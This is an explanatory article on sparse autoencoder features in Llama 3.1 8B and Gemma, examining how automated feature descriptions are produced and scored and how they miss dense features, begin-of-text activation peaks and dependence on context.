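# Do sparse autoencoder features track a language model's computation, or only patterns in its activations on sample text?

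## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and where does its description come from?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a large language model to split that state into parts, called features, that a person can name. An SAE for a single layer can have tens of thousands of features, sometimes millions, and public websites list them under labels such as "mentions of coffee and related terms" or "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness". The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its output. If the labels are accurate and the model computes with the features, both of which researchers dispute, then an SAE offers something close to a readable record of what the model is doing.

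A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect a river mentioned ten words before. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

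Reading an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are in use at once. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists the hypothesis's assumptions: an activation is a sum of independent parts, each part has a direction and a length that gives its strength, few parts are active at a time, and there are more parts than dimensions. The paper calls the hypothesis a valuable framework but cites counterexamples, which seems about right. An SAE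 is an attempt to undo superposition, so it relies on these assumptions too.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has one job, which is to rebuild its input. The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $D$ numbers and computes $F$ feature activations from it, where $F$ is several times larger than $D$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, F$$

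ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Feature $i$ therefore fires when $\mathbf{x}$ points far enough along the direction $\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i$, and the bias $b^{enc}_i$ sets how far is enough. The decoder then goes the other way:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{dec}_i + \mathbf{b}^{dec}$$

Every feature that fires adds its own decoder direction to the reconstruction, scaled by how strongly it fires. So a feature consists of a rule for when it fires and a direction that it contributes, and the two need not line up. Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce a loss:

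$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises feature activation, pushing most features to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second penalty relative to the first. Without the second penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could copy its input perfectly without separating the patterns in it.

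Neither term in the loss involves the model's later layers or its output. The loss therefore falls by the same amount whether the autoencoder reproduces a part of the activation that the model later uses or an equally large part that it does not use.

The Llama Scope SAEs use a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty on activation and keeps only the $K$ strongest features for each token, setting the others to zero. A feature can therefore stay at zero because other features are stronger. To avoid this, Llama Scope replaces the TopK rule after training with a fixed threshold that lets $K$ features through on average, so whether a feature fires no longer depends on the strength of the others. The training text came from SlimPajama, an open collection of web pages, code, books and papers, with documents cut to 1,024 tokens. Training excluded activations on the special marker that opens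 each document.

Three measures recur in work on SAEs. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. Density is the share of tokens on which one particular feature fires. The densities of all the features in an SAE add up to its L0, so with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, say, the average feature fires on about 0.15% of tokens. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, which He and colleagues compute as

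$$EV = 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2}$$

This formula is slightly generous. It divides by the squared length of $\mathbf{x}$, while the textbook version divides by the spread around the average activation, so whatever all activations have in common counts as explained. He and colleagues also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse its next-token predictions get. This check uses the model's output, but they run it after training, and it gives one number for the whole SAE rather than one for each feature.

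### From excerpts to a description

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't produce descriptions of its features. Feature 9463 in layer 18, for example, is a row of numbers in one matrix and a column in another, and someone still has to find out what it responds to. Each layer has tens of thousands of features, so people leave this work to a second language model. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 for individual neurons, and researchers at Anthropic applied it to SAE features later that year.

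Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, document an open version of the procedure. They run 10 million tokens of sample text through the model and the SAE, in chunks of 256 tokens, and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and note after each excerpt how strongly the feature fires. They then ask Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger relative of the 8B model, to describe concisely what the 40 excerpts have in common, and its answer becomes the feature's description. The procedure costs only about $200 per million features, which explains why so many descriptions exist.

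A feature's description depends a good deal on which excerpts it is based on. When Paulo and colleagues used only the top-activating excerpts, the descriptions were short and specific, and they fitted the strong firings well but missed much of the rest. Excerpts sampled evenly from weak to strong firings gave descriptions that covered more, but some were too broad to identify anything in particular.

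The choice of text matters too. One of the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used has 131,000 features and was trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of its features in a layer never fired in the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired. So a feature that never fires in one sample can fire in another, and when a feature fires rarely, the describing model has few examples to work from.

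Most of the features discussed below have pages on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features for many models. Neuronpedia lists 24,576 prompts behind the page of one layer-30 Llama Scope feature. For a feature in the larger Llama Scope set, it lists the same number of prompts at 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens of SlimPajama. According to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, the model that writes the descriptions uses OpenAI's original prompt, which presents an excerpt as a list of tokens with an activation beside each. Both feature pages are marked "No Scores", so they give a description but no measure of how well it fits.

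### Scoring a description

The common methods for scoring a feature's description all give it to a language model and check how well the model can then predict the feature's activations.

In simulation scoring, the model predicts an activation for every token in an excerpt, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In detection scoring, the model is given the description and a whole excerpt, and predicts only whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the model sees excerpts with some tokens marked, and must judge whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fired. Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions, and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The automatic scores therefore follow human judgement fairly well, though the human raters also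 judged descriptions against excerpts and had no independent way to know what the feature is for.

A worked case shows what a detection score can miss. The research group EleutherAI, in a 2024 post on an earlier version of the same pipeline, discusses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Their test uses 50 excerpts on which a feature fires and 20 random ones on which it does not, and the score is balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates:

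$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firing excerpts recognised}}{50} + \frac{\text{non-firing excerpts recognised}}{20}\right)$$

Suppose that 30 of the 50 firing excerpts contain "don't stop" and the other 20 contain "won't stop". The description "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A careful scorer recognises 30 of the 50 firing excerpts and correctly rejects all 20 random excerpts, so the score is ½(0.6 + 1) = 0.8. The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because it also covers phrases like "bus stop", on which the feature does not fire. But the scorer recognises all 50 firing excerpts, and the 20 random excerpts probably do not contain "stop", so the scorer rejects those correctly too and the score is 1.0. Replacing the random excerpts with 20 that use "stop" in other ways lowers the score to ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, which is what guessing would achieve.

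EleutherAI acknowledges in its post that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and it experimented with harder ones taken from features with similar decoder directions. It also reversed the test by giving a language model the description and asking it to write ten sentences that should make the feature fire. For a significant fraction of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, the sentences did not make the feature fire. The model may have written poor sentences, or the descriptions may have lacked some context that the feature needs, a gap the usual scores would not have revealed. Features can also score well even when there is little or nothing learned for them to reflect.

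### What the procedure covers

A description summarises when a feature fires, based on a sample of text excerpts. It doesn't take into account text unlike the sample, or patterns that extend beyond an excerpt. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on long stretches of text, because 32 tokens are too few to show the pattern. Descriptions also don't normally take into account the feature's effect on what the model writes, although some newer methods show the describing model which output tokens a feature promotes. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, for example, supplies the top ten.

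Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that such descriptions report what the excerpts have in common and not what the feature represents. Instead of using excerpts, they add a feature's decoder direction to a language model's internal state and fine-tune the model's later layers to describe the direction in words. But the fine-tuning data are ordinary Neuronpedia descriptions, filtered for quality, and they test the method by its agreement with other descriptions of the same kind. In the best setting, agreement reached 56.1% on a broad sample of features that had passed the strictest filter. Since the reference descriptions came from excerpts, even full agreement would not answer the original objection, as they more or less concede when they say that agreement does not establish correctness.

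### A study of coffee features

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested descriptions of this kind by hand, targeting a set of claims from Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They reported features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise, many of which worked across languages. Claude's internals are not public, so Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama Scope SAEs for the residual stream, one for each of the 32 layers, with 32,768 features each. They state their assumption that similar models develop similar features, so that problems in Llama are at least indicative of problems elsewhere.

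Ronge and colleagues took the descriptions from Neuronpedia and say that o4-mini wrote them. Neuronpedia's page for one of the coffee features in the study's list credits gpt-4o-mini, an older model, so the paper may have named the wrong model. That error would not change the findings, which concern the descriptions as published, but a stronger model might have made fewer of the mistakes.

The study's main limit is its sample. Ronge and colleagues picked features by hand, tested them on short passages and single phrases, and present the results as examples without claiming they are representative. They argue that if people are to rely on a method for safety, a few easily found failures are already a reason for concern. That is a fair reply to a claim that the method is reliable, but this study alone can't show how often descriptions are misleading. The rate could be one in three or one in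 three hundred.

Ronge and colleagues began with a feature that works: number 9463 in layer 18 (written 18/9463), described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". They chose it because it had a clear meaning and a normal firing pattern. On an English passage about a barista at work, it fires on "coffee", "espresso" and words around them, more strongly the closer the word is to coffee itself. It misses some specialist terms, including "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". The researchers then machine-translated the passage into German and Japanese and had native speakers check the translations. The feature fired on the coffee terms there too, so it doesn't respond only to English spellings.

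They also checked whether the feature stays inactive on text that isn't about coffee, using four sentences for each step of a four-step relevance scale from Templeton and colleagues. Sentences at the first step have no connection to coffee (quantum fluctuations in vacuum energy). Those at the second have a vague connection (people gathering in bistros before work), those at the third mention coffee loosely (a macchiato instead of the usual hot chocolate), and those at the fourth are directly about coffee (a creamy cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse). Both the highest activation and the average non-zero activation rose at every step.

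This is decent evidence that the description fits, because a reader who had only the description would have predicted the results correctly. But the test used only sixteen sentences, all written for it, and the sentences nearer the top of the scale also contain more coffee words, so the test can't show whether the feature responds to the topic or the vocabulary.

A reader can't tell from a feature's page whether the feature is one of the good ones. Ronge and colleagues ask whether a feature could have an abnormal firing pattern that never shows up in its description. They also ask whether descriptions could hide how much a feature's firing depends on context, which matters because so much of a transformer's ability comes from its use of context.

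Both questions concern what a description lets us infer about when the feature fires. Anyone who reads "mentions of coffee" and concludes that Llama is using the idea of coffee when the feature fires is also making a second inference, from the feature to the model's computation. Even a perfect description would not justify that inference, because the SAE was trained to reconstruct activations, the describing model worked from excerpts where the feature fired, and nobody checked whether Llama's later layers use the feature.

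## Which unusual firing patterns do feature descriptions leave out?

Ronge and colleagues found two unusual firing patterns that the features' descriptions leave out. Some features, which they call hyperactive, fire on more than 90% of tokens. For example, feature 3179 in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B has the description "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", but it fires on 96.67% of tokens. They also found features that fire far more strongly on the begin-of-text token, the special marker that opens every input, than on any real text.

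| Feature | Description (shortened) | Unusual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 15/3179 | climate change and its impacts | fires on 96.67% of tokens |
| 15/9478 | regulatory or operational frameworks | fires on 93.50% of tokens |
| 24/29371 | numerical data and statistics | fires on 94.95% of tokens |
| 1/5371 | occurrences of the word "this" | reaches 245.0 on the begin-of-text token |
| 20/6246 | monetary values and financial information | reaches 156.0 on the begin-of-text token |
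| 20/21737 | weight loss and body shaping | reaches 100.5 on the begin-of-text token |

Ronge and colleagues don't say how many such features exist, but even a few can matter. The two layer-15 features in the table belong to the same SAE, and their densities add up to 1.9, so both fire on most tokens. Delisle and Tan measured an L0 of 32 for the Llama Scope SAE at layer 16 in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). If layer 15 is similar, two features out of 32,768 account for about 6% of all the firing in that layer.

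### Why the descriptions miss these patterns

The model that writes a description isn't given the feature's density. Non-zero activations beside nearly every token might hint that the density is high, but the model's task is to find what the excerpts have in common. If the excerpts with the strongest activations all come from articles about climate change, "climate change" is a reasonable answer.

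Those excerpts contain only a tiny fraction of a hyperactive feature's firings. In a sample of 3.1 million tokens, a feature with a density of 96.67% fires about 3 million times. Forty excerpts of 32 tokens contain at most 1,280 of those firings, or 0.04%. If the excerpts are the top-activating ones, they are also unusual, and another text sample could put different excerpts at the top.

Choosing excerpts at random would help, but less than one might expect. Suppose that a feature has a second firing pattern, which shows up in one of every twenty excerpts on which it fires. The chance that 15 independently chosen excerpts all miss it is

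$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

With 40 excerpts the chance falls to 13%, and it takes 59 to get it below 5%. This assumes the excerpts are independent, but those from the same document or website are not. If the second pattern occurs only at weak activations, it won't appear in the top-activating excerpts, however many there are.

Scoring the description may not catch the problem either. Detection scoring needs some passages where the feature never fires, and a feature that fires on 97% of tokens leaves almost none. If firings were independent from token to token, fewer than one in a million four-token passages would contain no firings. Real firings cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but it can't exceed 3%, because these passages can only be made up of the 3% of tokens where the feature doesn't fire. Without them, only the half of the score based on passages where the feature fires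 remains, and the description "any text" would get full marks on that half.

The other half could still show that the climate description is inadequate. If 1% of randomly chosen firing excerpts concern the climate, a careful scorer recognises only that 1%, and the description fails badly. The same description might pass easily if the test uses top-activating excerpts. The result therefore depends heavily on where the test excerpts come from, and a reader couldn't learn that from a single score on a feature's page.

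### Weak activations

The same gap affects features with an ordinary density. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic cautioned in 2023, in a line quoted by Ronge and colleagues, that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". Polysemanticity means having several unrelated meanings. A feature could fire strongly on coffee and weakly on something unrelated, and a description based on its strongest firings would mention only coffee.

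A feature's weak firings don't always differ in meaning from its strong ones. On the barista passage, the coffee feature's weaker firings fell on words related to coffee, so the feature seemed to keep its meaning and fire less on less closely related words. The broader test by Paulo and colleagues suggests the opposite, since descriptions based on the strongest excerpts missed many of the other firings. But a description can miss weak firings because it is too narrow or because the feature has a second meaning, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

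The Llama Scope SAEs from He and colleagues also have a fixed threshold that removes the weakest activations, and a feature's direction may carry information below that threshold. For some features, such as those that track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, the strength of the activation may itself be the information, so it makes little sense to ask what the feature means when it fires.

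### What do dense features encode?

A feature like 15/3179 could come about in several ways. It may be useful but wrongly described, because the describing model was shown examples of only one of its many subjects. It may carry information that has no topic but that Llama uses on every token. Or it may be an artifact of SAE training, in which case its density tells us little about Llama.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case against dismissing dense features as artefacts. The paper counts a feature as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and mostly studies Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

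To test whether the training procedure creates dense features, they removed the directions spanned by a layer 25 SAE's dense features from the model's activations. They then trained a new SAE on what remained, and it learned almost no dense features. As a control, they removed the directions of an equally large set of ordinary features, and the new SAE still learned many dense ones. They ran the test on SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. In the original SAEs, the number of dense features also settled early and didn't fall with longer training.

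If SAE training created dense features regardless of its input, the new SAE should have developed them in other directions. It didn't, so the density seems to come from the activations. But the test covered only one layer of one model, and it didn't examine the model's output, so it can't show whether the model uses these directions.

Sun and colleagues therefore looked at what the features encode, and some of their tests involve the model's output. The best example concerns features that lie substantially in directions with almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. These make up only 0.4% of the layer-25 features but 40% of the dense ones. Reading excerpts doesn't reveal their purpose. The model rescales its final vector according to the vector's length before computing probabilities, so adding length in one of these directions shrinks the vector's other components and makes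 the prediction less confident. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one such pair of features, the predictions became more confident. Most of this effect disappeared when they also held the rescaling fixed. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, although some other features in the same group had a negligible effect.

Their other categories rest on a mixture of tests:

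- Position features follow a token's distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole input. The evidence is a rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value, across 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. Inserting extra line breaks didn't disturb a paragraph feature, which suggests that it follows actual paragraphs.
- Alphabet features raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. At layer 25 they account for 20% of the dense features. Sun and colleagues found them from the decoder weights, without changing anything in the running model.
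- Meaningful-word features respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as opposed to words like "the" and "in". Knowing which kind a token is predicts the firing of many early-layer dense features fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A description based on input excerpts would probably miss an alphabet feature, because the letter belongs to a token that hasn't appeared yet. A position feature would also be hard to describe this way, because the excerpts could be about anything.

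The category most relevant to "climate change" is what Sun and colleagues call context-binding features. These fire on long stretches of text and seem to follow one of the main ideas in a document, but the idea differs from document to document. The researchers asked a language model to describe feature 7541 in layer 12 from five excerpts at a time. When the five came from the same document, the descriptions were specific, and any of them would look normal on a feature page. For one document, the model wrote "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", and for others it described a book series, authoritarian politics and childhood trauma. When the five came from different documents, the descriptions were vague, such as lists of related items.

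Sun and colleagues tested whether these features affect the model's writing by steering it towards one feature or the other in a pair. A judge model then compared the continuation with phrases on which each feature had fired. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the text towards the steered feature's phrases. Among the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the phrases came from the prompt itself, and 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. A continuation normally stays on its prompt's subject, so it would resemble phrases from other documents less even without context-binding, which weakens this contrast as evidence. Sun and colleagues accept that the features might instead represent something general and hard to name.

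They also say they have explained fewer than half of the dense features, and that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse ones. So the title claims more than the paper establishes, which is that dense features as a group aren't simply bugs. We can't infer from that what any particular dense feature is.

### Features that fire on nearly everything

The features that Sun and colleagues studied mostly fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, which leaves a large gap to 15/3179. The gap is more puzzling because dense features in their SAEs tend to come in antipodal pairs, in which one feature's encoder and decoder directions are nearly opposite to the other's. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. Each pair covers a single line through activation space, with one feature for each direction.

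Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the loss of a standard SAE is enough to produce this. Suppose that the signal is one number $x$ per token. A feature's activation can't be negative, so the SAE sets a zero point $b$ and uses features to cover the distance from it. If reconstruction is nearly perfect, the penalty on activation is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x - b|$$

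and the value of $b$ that makes this smallest is the median of $x$. When more than half of the tokens share the lowest value of $x$, that value is the median, everything else lies above it, and one feature is enough. Otherwise there are tokens on both sides of the median and the SAE needs two features that point in opposite directions, each firing on at most half of the tokens. The pairs disappear when researchers use SAEs that allow negative activations. So the signal may come from the model, but the SAE's rules split it into two features, each with its own description.

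On this account, no feature should fire on 97% of tokens. But Dorrell's derivation depends on a penalty on activation, which Llama Scope's TopK training leaves out. A TopK SAE could therefore put its zero point below nearly all values of $x$ and use one feature that is almost always on. That feature would reconstruct the signal as well as a pair would, and either option would use one of the $K$ places on each token. Nothing in the loss rules out the single feature, although Sun and colleagues found pairs in TopK SAEs too.

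That would make the density of 15/3179 mostly a product of SAE training, even if the underlying signal is real. Sun and colleagues found that some of their most frequent features have decoder directions closely aligned with the SAE's bias, the fixed vector that it adds to every reconstruction. A feature that is always on at about the same strength has nearly the same effect as that bias. It is a conjecture that 15/3179 is such a feature, but it would be easy to check by comparing its decoder direction with the bias and measuring how much its activation varies. There may be nothing to describe if the activation hardly varies. If it varies a lot, the description should explain the variation, and "climate change" might be a fair description of its strongest activations.

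### Why some features peak on the first token

The background to the begin-of-text peaks is better understood. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examined extremely large values in a few dimensions of a model's activations, at a few token positions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found such values at the first position in nearly all the models it covered, whatever the token there. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention at that position applies the same fixed transformation in every prompt. This transformation pushes the token's vector towards a direction that a feed-forward block then amplifies enormously.

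Later tokens then give the first token a large share of their attention, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head that puts most of its weight on the first token brings in little information from the others. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this keeps the model from mixing information between tokens too much. If a model always had a begin-of-text token in training, removing that token removes the sink.

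Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the activations at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 3% when the first position is left out. When they replaced every token's value along this direction with the overall average, the model's prediction error rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats. When they used the average for each position instead, the error stayed at 2.60. So the model depends on the large value at the first position, but that value needn't carry any information about the text.

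An SAE can still split the large direction at the begin-of-text token into features arbitrarily. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on Llama with that token included, and 62 features fired almost only on it. When they repeated the training from a different random start, only 3% of the 62 had a counterpart. Several features can together reconstruct one large direction while their other contributions cancel out, and they can do so in infinitely many ways. The model's computation depends on that direction, but its division into those 62 features comes from the SAE's training run.

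Feature 20/6246, the one for monetary values, needs a somewhat different explanation. Ronge and colleagues say that activity on the begin-of-text token is to be expected because all the training samples contain it. The samples do, but SAE training skipped its activations and so never adjusted the features to that token. Before the bias and the threshold, a feature's activation is

$$\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = \|\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|\cos\theta$$

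where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. If $\mathbf{x}$ is 100 times longer than usual, a hundredth of the usual alignment gives the same activation. A feature for monetary values could therefore reach 156.0 by a slight accident of direction.

Delisle and Tan provide some support for this from GPT-2, showing that an SAE can reconstruct extremely long activations very badly if it was trained without them. When they tested such SAEs on all tokens, the squared reconstruction error was 3.5 times the total variance, compared with 0.4% of the variance for SAEs whose training included those activations.

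The description of 20/6246 may well be right about ordinary text. Ronge and colleagues could steer the model with this feature and with 20/21737 in line with the features' descriptions, though a little more erratically than with others. The ranking of excerpts also probably ignored the begin-of-text token. The token's internal state is the same in every prompt, so otherwise every excerpt containing it would have had the same maximum of 156.0, and the ranking would have had nothing to do with money.

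The omission can still mislead someone who uses the feature. Templeton and colleagues set features to multiples of their maximum activation. Five times this feature's maximum of 156.0 would be 780, a level that has no relation to how the feature behaves on text. Ronge and colleagues multiplied the current activation instead, which avoids the problem on ordinary tokens. But if they also intervened on the begin-of-text token, which receives much of the model's attention, a steering coefficient of 2 would have added 312 to the feature there. That might be why the steering was erratic.

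## Do descriptions hide how much a feature depends on context?

Ronge and colleagues also ask whether descriptions of features with ordinary firing patterns hide how much those features depend on context. A feature described as "references to coffee" might fire on the word "coffee" wherever it appears, or only after certain other words, and a reader couldn't tell which from the description. This matters when someone uses the feature to monitor what a model is writing about, because a feature that fires only after a particular phrase will miss most mentions of its subject.

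### How context reaches a feature

A transformer starts with the same vector for a word every time the word appears, so any difference in how it represents the word in two passages must come from attention. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token, and a key vector and a value vector from every token up to that point. It compares the query with each key to get its attention weights. It then uses these weights to average the values and adds a transformed version of the average to the current token's residual stream.

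Information can also move between tokens in several steps. In "the coffee she bought was cold", one layer can move information from "coffee" to "bought", and a later layer can move it from "bought" to "cold". In Llama, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later text doesn't affect its activation.

The activation that an SAE receives is therefore a sum. For token $t$ after $L$ layers,

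$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{e}_t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{a}_t^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{m}_t^{\ell}$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the starting vector for the word, $\mathbf{a}_t^{\ell}$ is what attention added in layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{m}_t^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward block added. The encoder multiplies the whole sum by the feature's direction, so the number that decides whether the feature fires is a sum too:

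$$\mathbf{w}^{enc} \cdot \mathbf{x}_t + b^{enc} = \mathbf{w}^{enc} \cdot \mathbf{e}_t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{w}^{enc} \cdot \mathbf{a}_t^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{w}^{enc} \cdot \mathbf{m}_t^{\ell} + b^{enc}$$

The first term depends only on the word. The attention terms can add information from earlier text, and the feed-forward terms depend on both the word and that text. For some features, the word alone pushes the total over the threshold. For others, the right context is enough with almost any word. Still others need contributions from both. The SAE processes each token's activation separately, so context can affect a feature only through the attention and feed-forward terms.

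### Three features, three degrees of dependence

Ronge and colleagues gave Llama fewer than twenty short phrases for each of three coffee features. Some were single words, and others had a few words before or after the word of interest.

Feature 18/7546 has the description "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it fires mainly on tokens that follow "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison" and "We drank poison." It doesn't fire on "coffee" alone.

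Feature 17/17320, described as "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance", fires weakly on "coffee" or "caffeine" alone and more strongly when other nearby words refer to coffee. It fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Evidently, "Africa" alone contributes too little to activate the feature, and attention adds the rest by bringing in information from "coffee". An example in the appendix fits this explanation less well, because the feature also seems to fire on the end of "Ethiopia" with no mention of coffee nearby. Ethiopia is a well-known source of coffee, so that word may contribute enough by itself.

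Feature 18/9463, from the barista passage, barely depends on context. It fires on "coffee" even after nonsense such as "iwern owk ail".

A reader couldn't have predicted these differences from the descriptions. The word "topics" in the description of 17/17320 might hint that the feature responds to more than single words, but nothing in the description of 18/7546 suggests that it responds to "coffee" only when a verb or a mention of a cup comes before it. This dependence on context also helps to explain why 18/7546 did poorly in another of the study's tests, where the terms appeared without that context. Ronge and colleagues picked ten terms to suit each feature's description, and those for 18/7546 included "Pinot Noir" and "cold brew". Its rescaled activations on these terms added up to only 0.48, compared with 1.89 for 18/9463.

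The description is misleading because, in ordinary writing, the word after "cup of" nearly always names a drink. "The feature fires on words for drinks" and "the feature fires on whatever someone drinks" therefore fit the same excerpts, and distinguishing them takes an odd phrase like "cup of poison". A larger sample of ordinary text would contain a few more such phrases, but they would still be rare among the excerpts.

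Ronge and colleagues conclude that feature 18/7546 is too sensitive to context for humans to interpret, at least with its current description. That qualification matters because "whatever someone is drinking" is easy to understand and fits the phrases they report better than the published description does. The problem may therefore be the description rather than the feature, though a handful of phrases can't confirm the new description either.

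The tests have two other limits. They never used more than a few words of context, so they can't detect whether a feature depends on text from a paragraph earlier. Also, a word tested "without context" has only the begin-of-text token before it, which is unusual. A feature that doesn't fire there might fire on the same word in the middle of almost any normal sentence. For 18/7546, it would be more useful to compare "She drank the coffee" with a sentence like "The price of coffee rose".

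### What excerpts leave out

A description can capture a feature's dependence on context only if the excerpts given to the describing model include that context. Meng and colleagues show 18 tokens on either side of the token where a feature peaks. If feature 17/17320 fired on "Africa" because of a mention of coffee 300 tokens earlier, the excerpt would include "Africa" but not the mention of coffee. The describing model might then reasonably produce the description "African countries". Half of the surrounding text shown comes after the peak, and although it may help to explain the passage, it can't have caused the feature to fire.

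Longer excerpts would solve only part of this, because the prompts are short too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Input to Output* that Neuronpedia's pages for a set of Gemma Scope SAEs draw on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each. The Llama Scope pages use prompts of the same length. A feature that fires only in response to something 300 tokens earlier can't fire on these prompts, so there is no excerpt to describe.

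If the display cuts off the text that made the feature fire, the feature's description will mention the wrong thing. If the prompt cuts it off, the feature appears to fire rarely or never, or its description is based only on the firings that need less context. This second failure may partly explain why Paulo and colleagues found that far fewer features stayed inactive when they used chunks of 1,024 tokens instead of 256.

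The SAE learned its features from activations with much more context behind them than the activations people use to describe those features. In a prompt of 128 tokens, the average token has about 64 tokens before it. Llama Scope cut its training text to 1,024 tokens, and in a full document of that length, the average token has about 512 tokens before it.

### Searching for the missing context

Another approach is to vary the context deliberately. Liu and colleagues built an agent, a language model that chooses its own tests and revises its descriptions based on the results, and applied it to features of Gemma 2 2B. One of the agent's tools places a begin-of-text token before each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, one at a time, and records which tokens make a feature fire.

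None of the candidate tokens made feature 3450 in layer 18 fire. From this result alone, someone might have thought the feature was dead. The agent then put "Despite" before each candidate. In a random sample of 50,000 tokens, four made the feature fire, so the agent repeated the scan with the whole vocabulary and found 39. The strongest was "soundness", with an activation of 9.75, followed by "flawless" at 9.06. "Manageable" and "reassurance" both reached 6.75.

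Both full scans covered the same tokens and differed only in one word of context, so they show clearly that the feature depends on context. The feature's meaning is less certain. The four words suggest something like favourable qualities in a concession ("despite its flawless record"). The agent's final description passed all of its tests, as the feature fired on sentences written to match the description and stayed inactive on near misses. But Liu and colleagues still treat the meaning as a hypothesis.

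Liu and colleagues also describe a feature whose dependence on context may have shown up indirectly. Most of the 45 Neuronpedia examples for feature 1830 in layer 18 peaked on "the". In the scan of single tokens, however, the feature fired strongly on "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian words "nei", "nella" and "nel", all of which mean "in the". The feature may fire on "the" when "in" comes before it, and on words that combine the two with no preceding context. If so, the scan made that context easier to notice than it was in the excerpts. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but running "the" after "in" and after other prepositions would.

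Scanning works best when one word of context is enough. Testing every token after every possible preceding token would take about 65 billion runs for Gemma's vocabulary, so the agent has to guess which contexts are worth trying. In an experiment with 100 features, it ran further scans for only five, all in layer 18. The agent looked further only when it judged the first results inadequate, so this count doesn't estimate how many features depend on context. A feature like 17/17320, which fires weakly on "coffee" alone, could pass the first scan even if most of its firings are on other words in articles about coffee.

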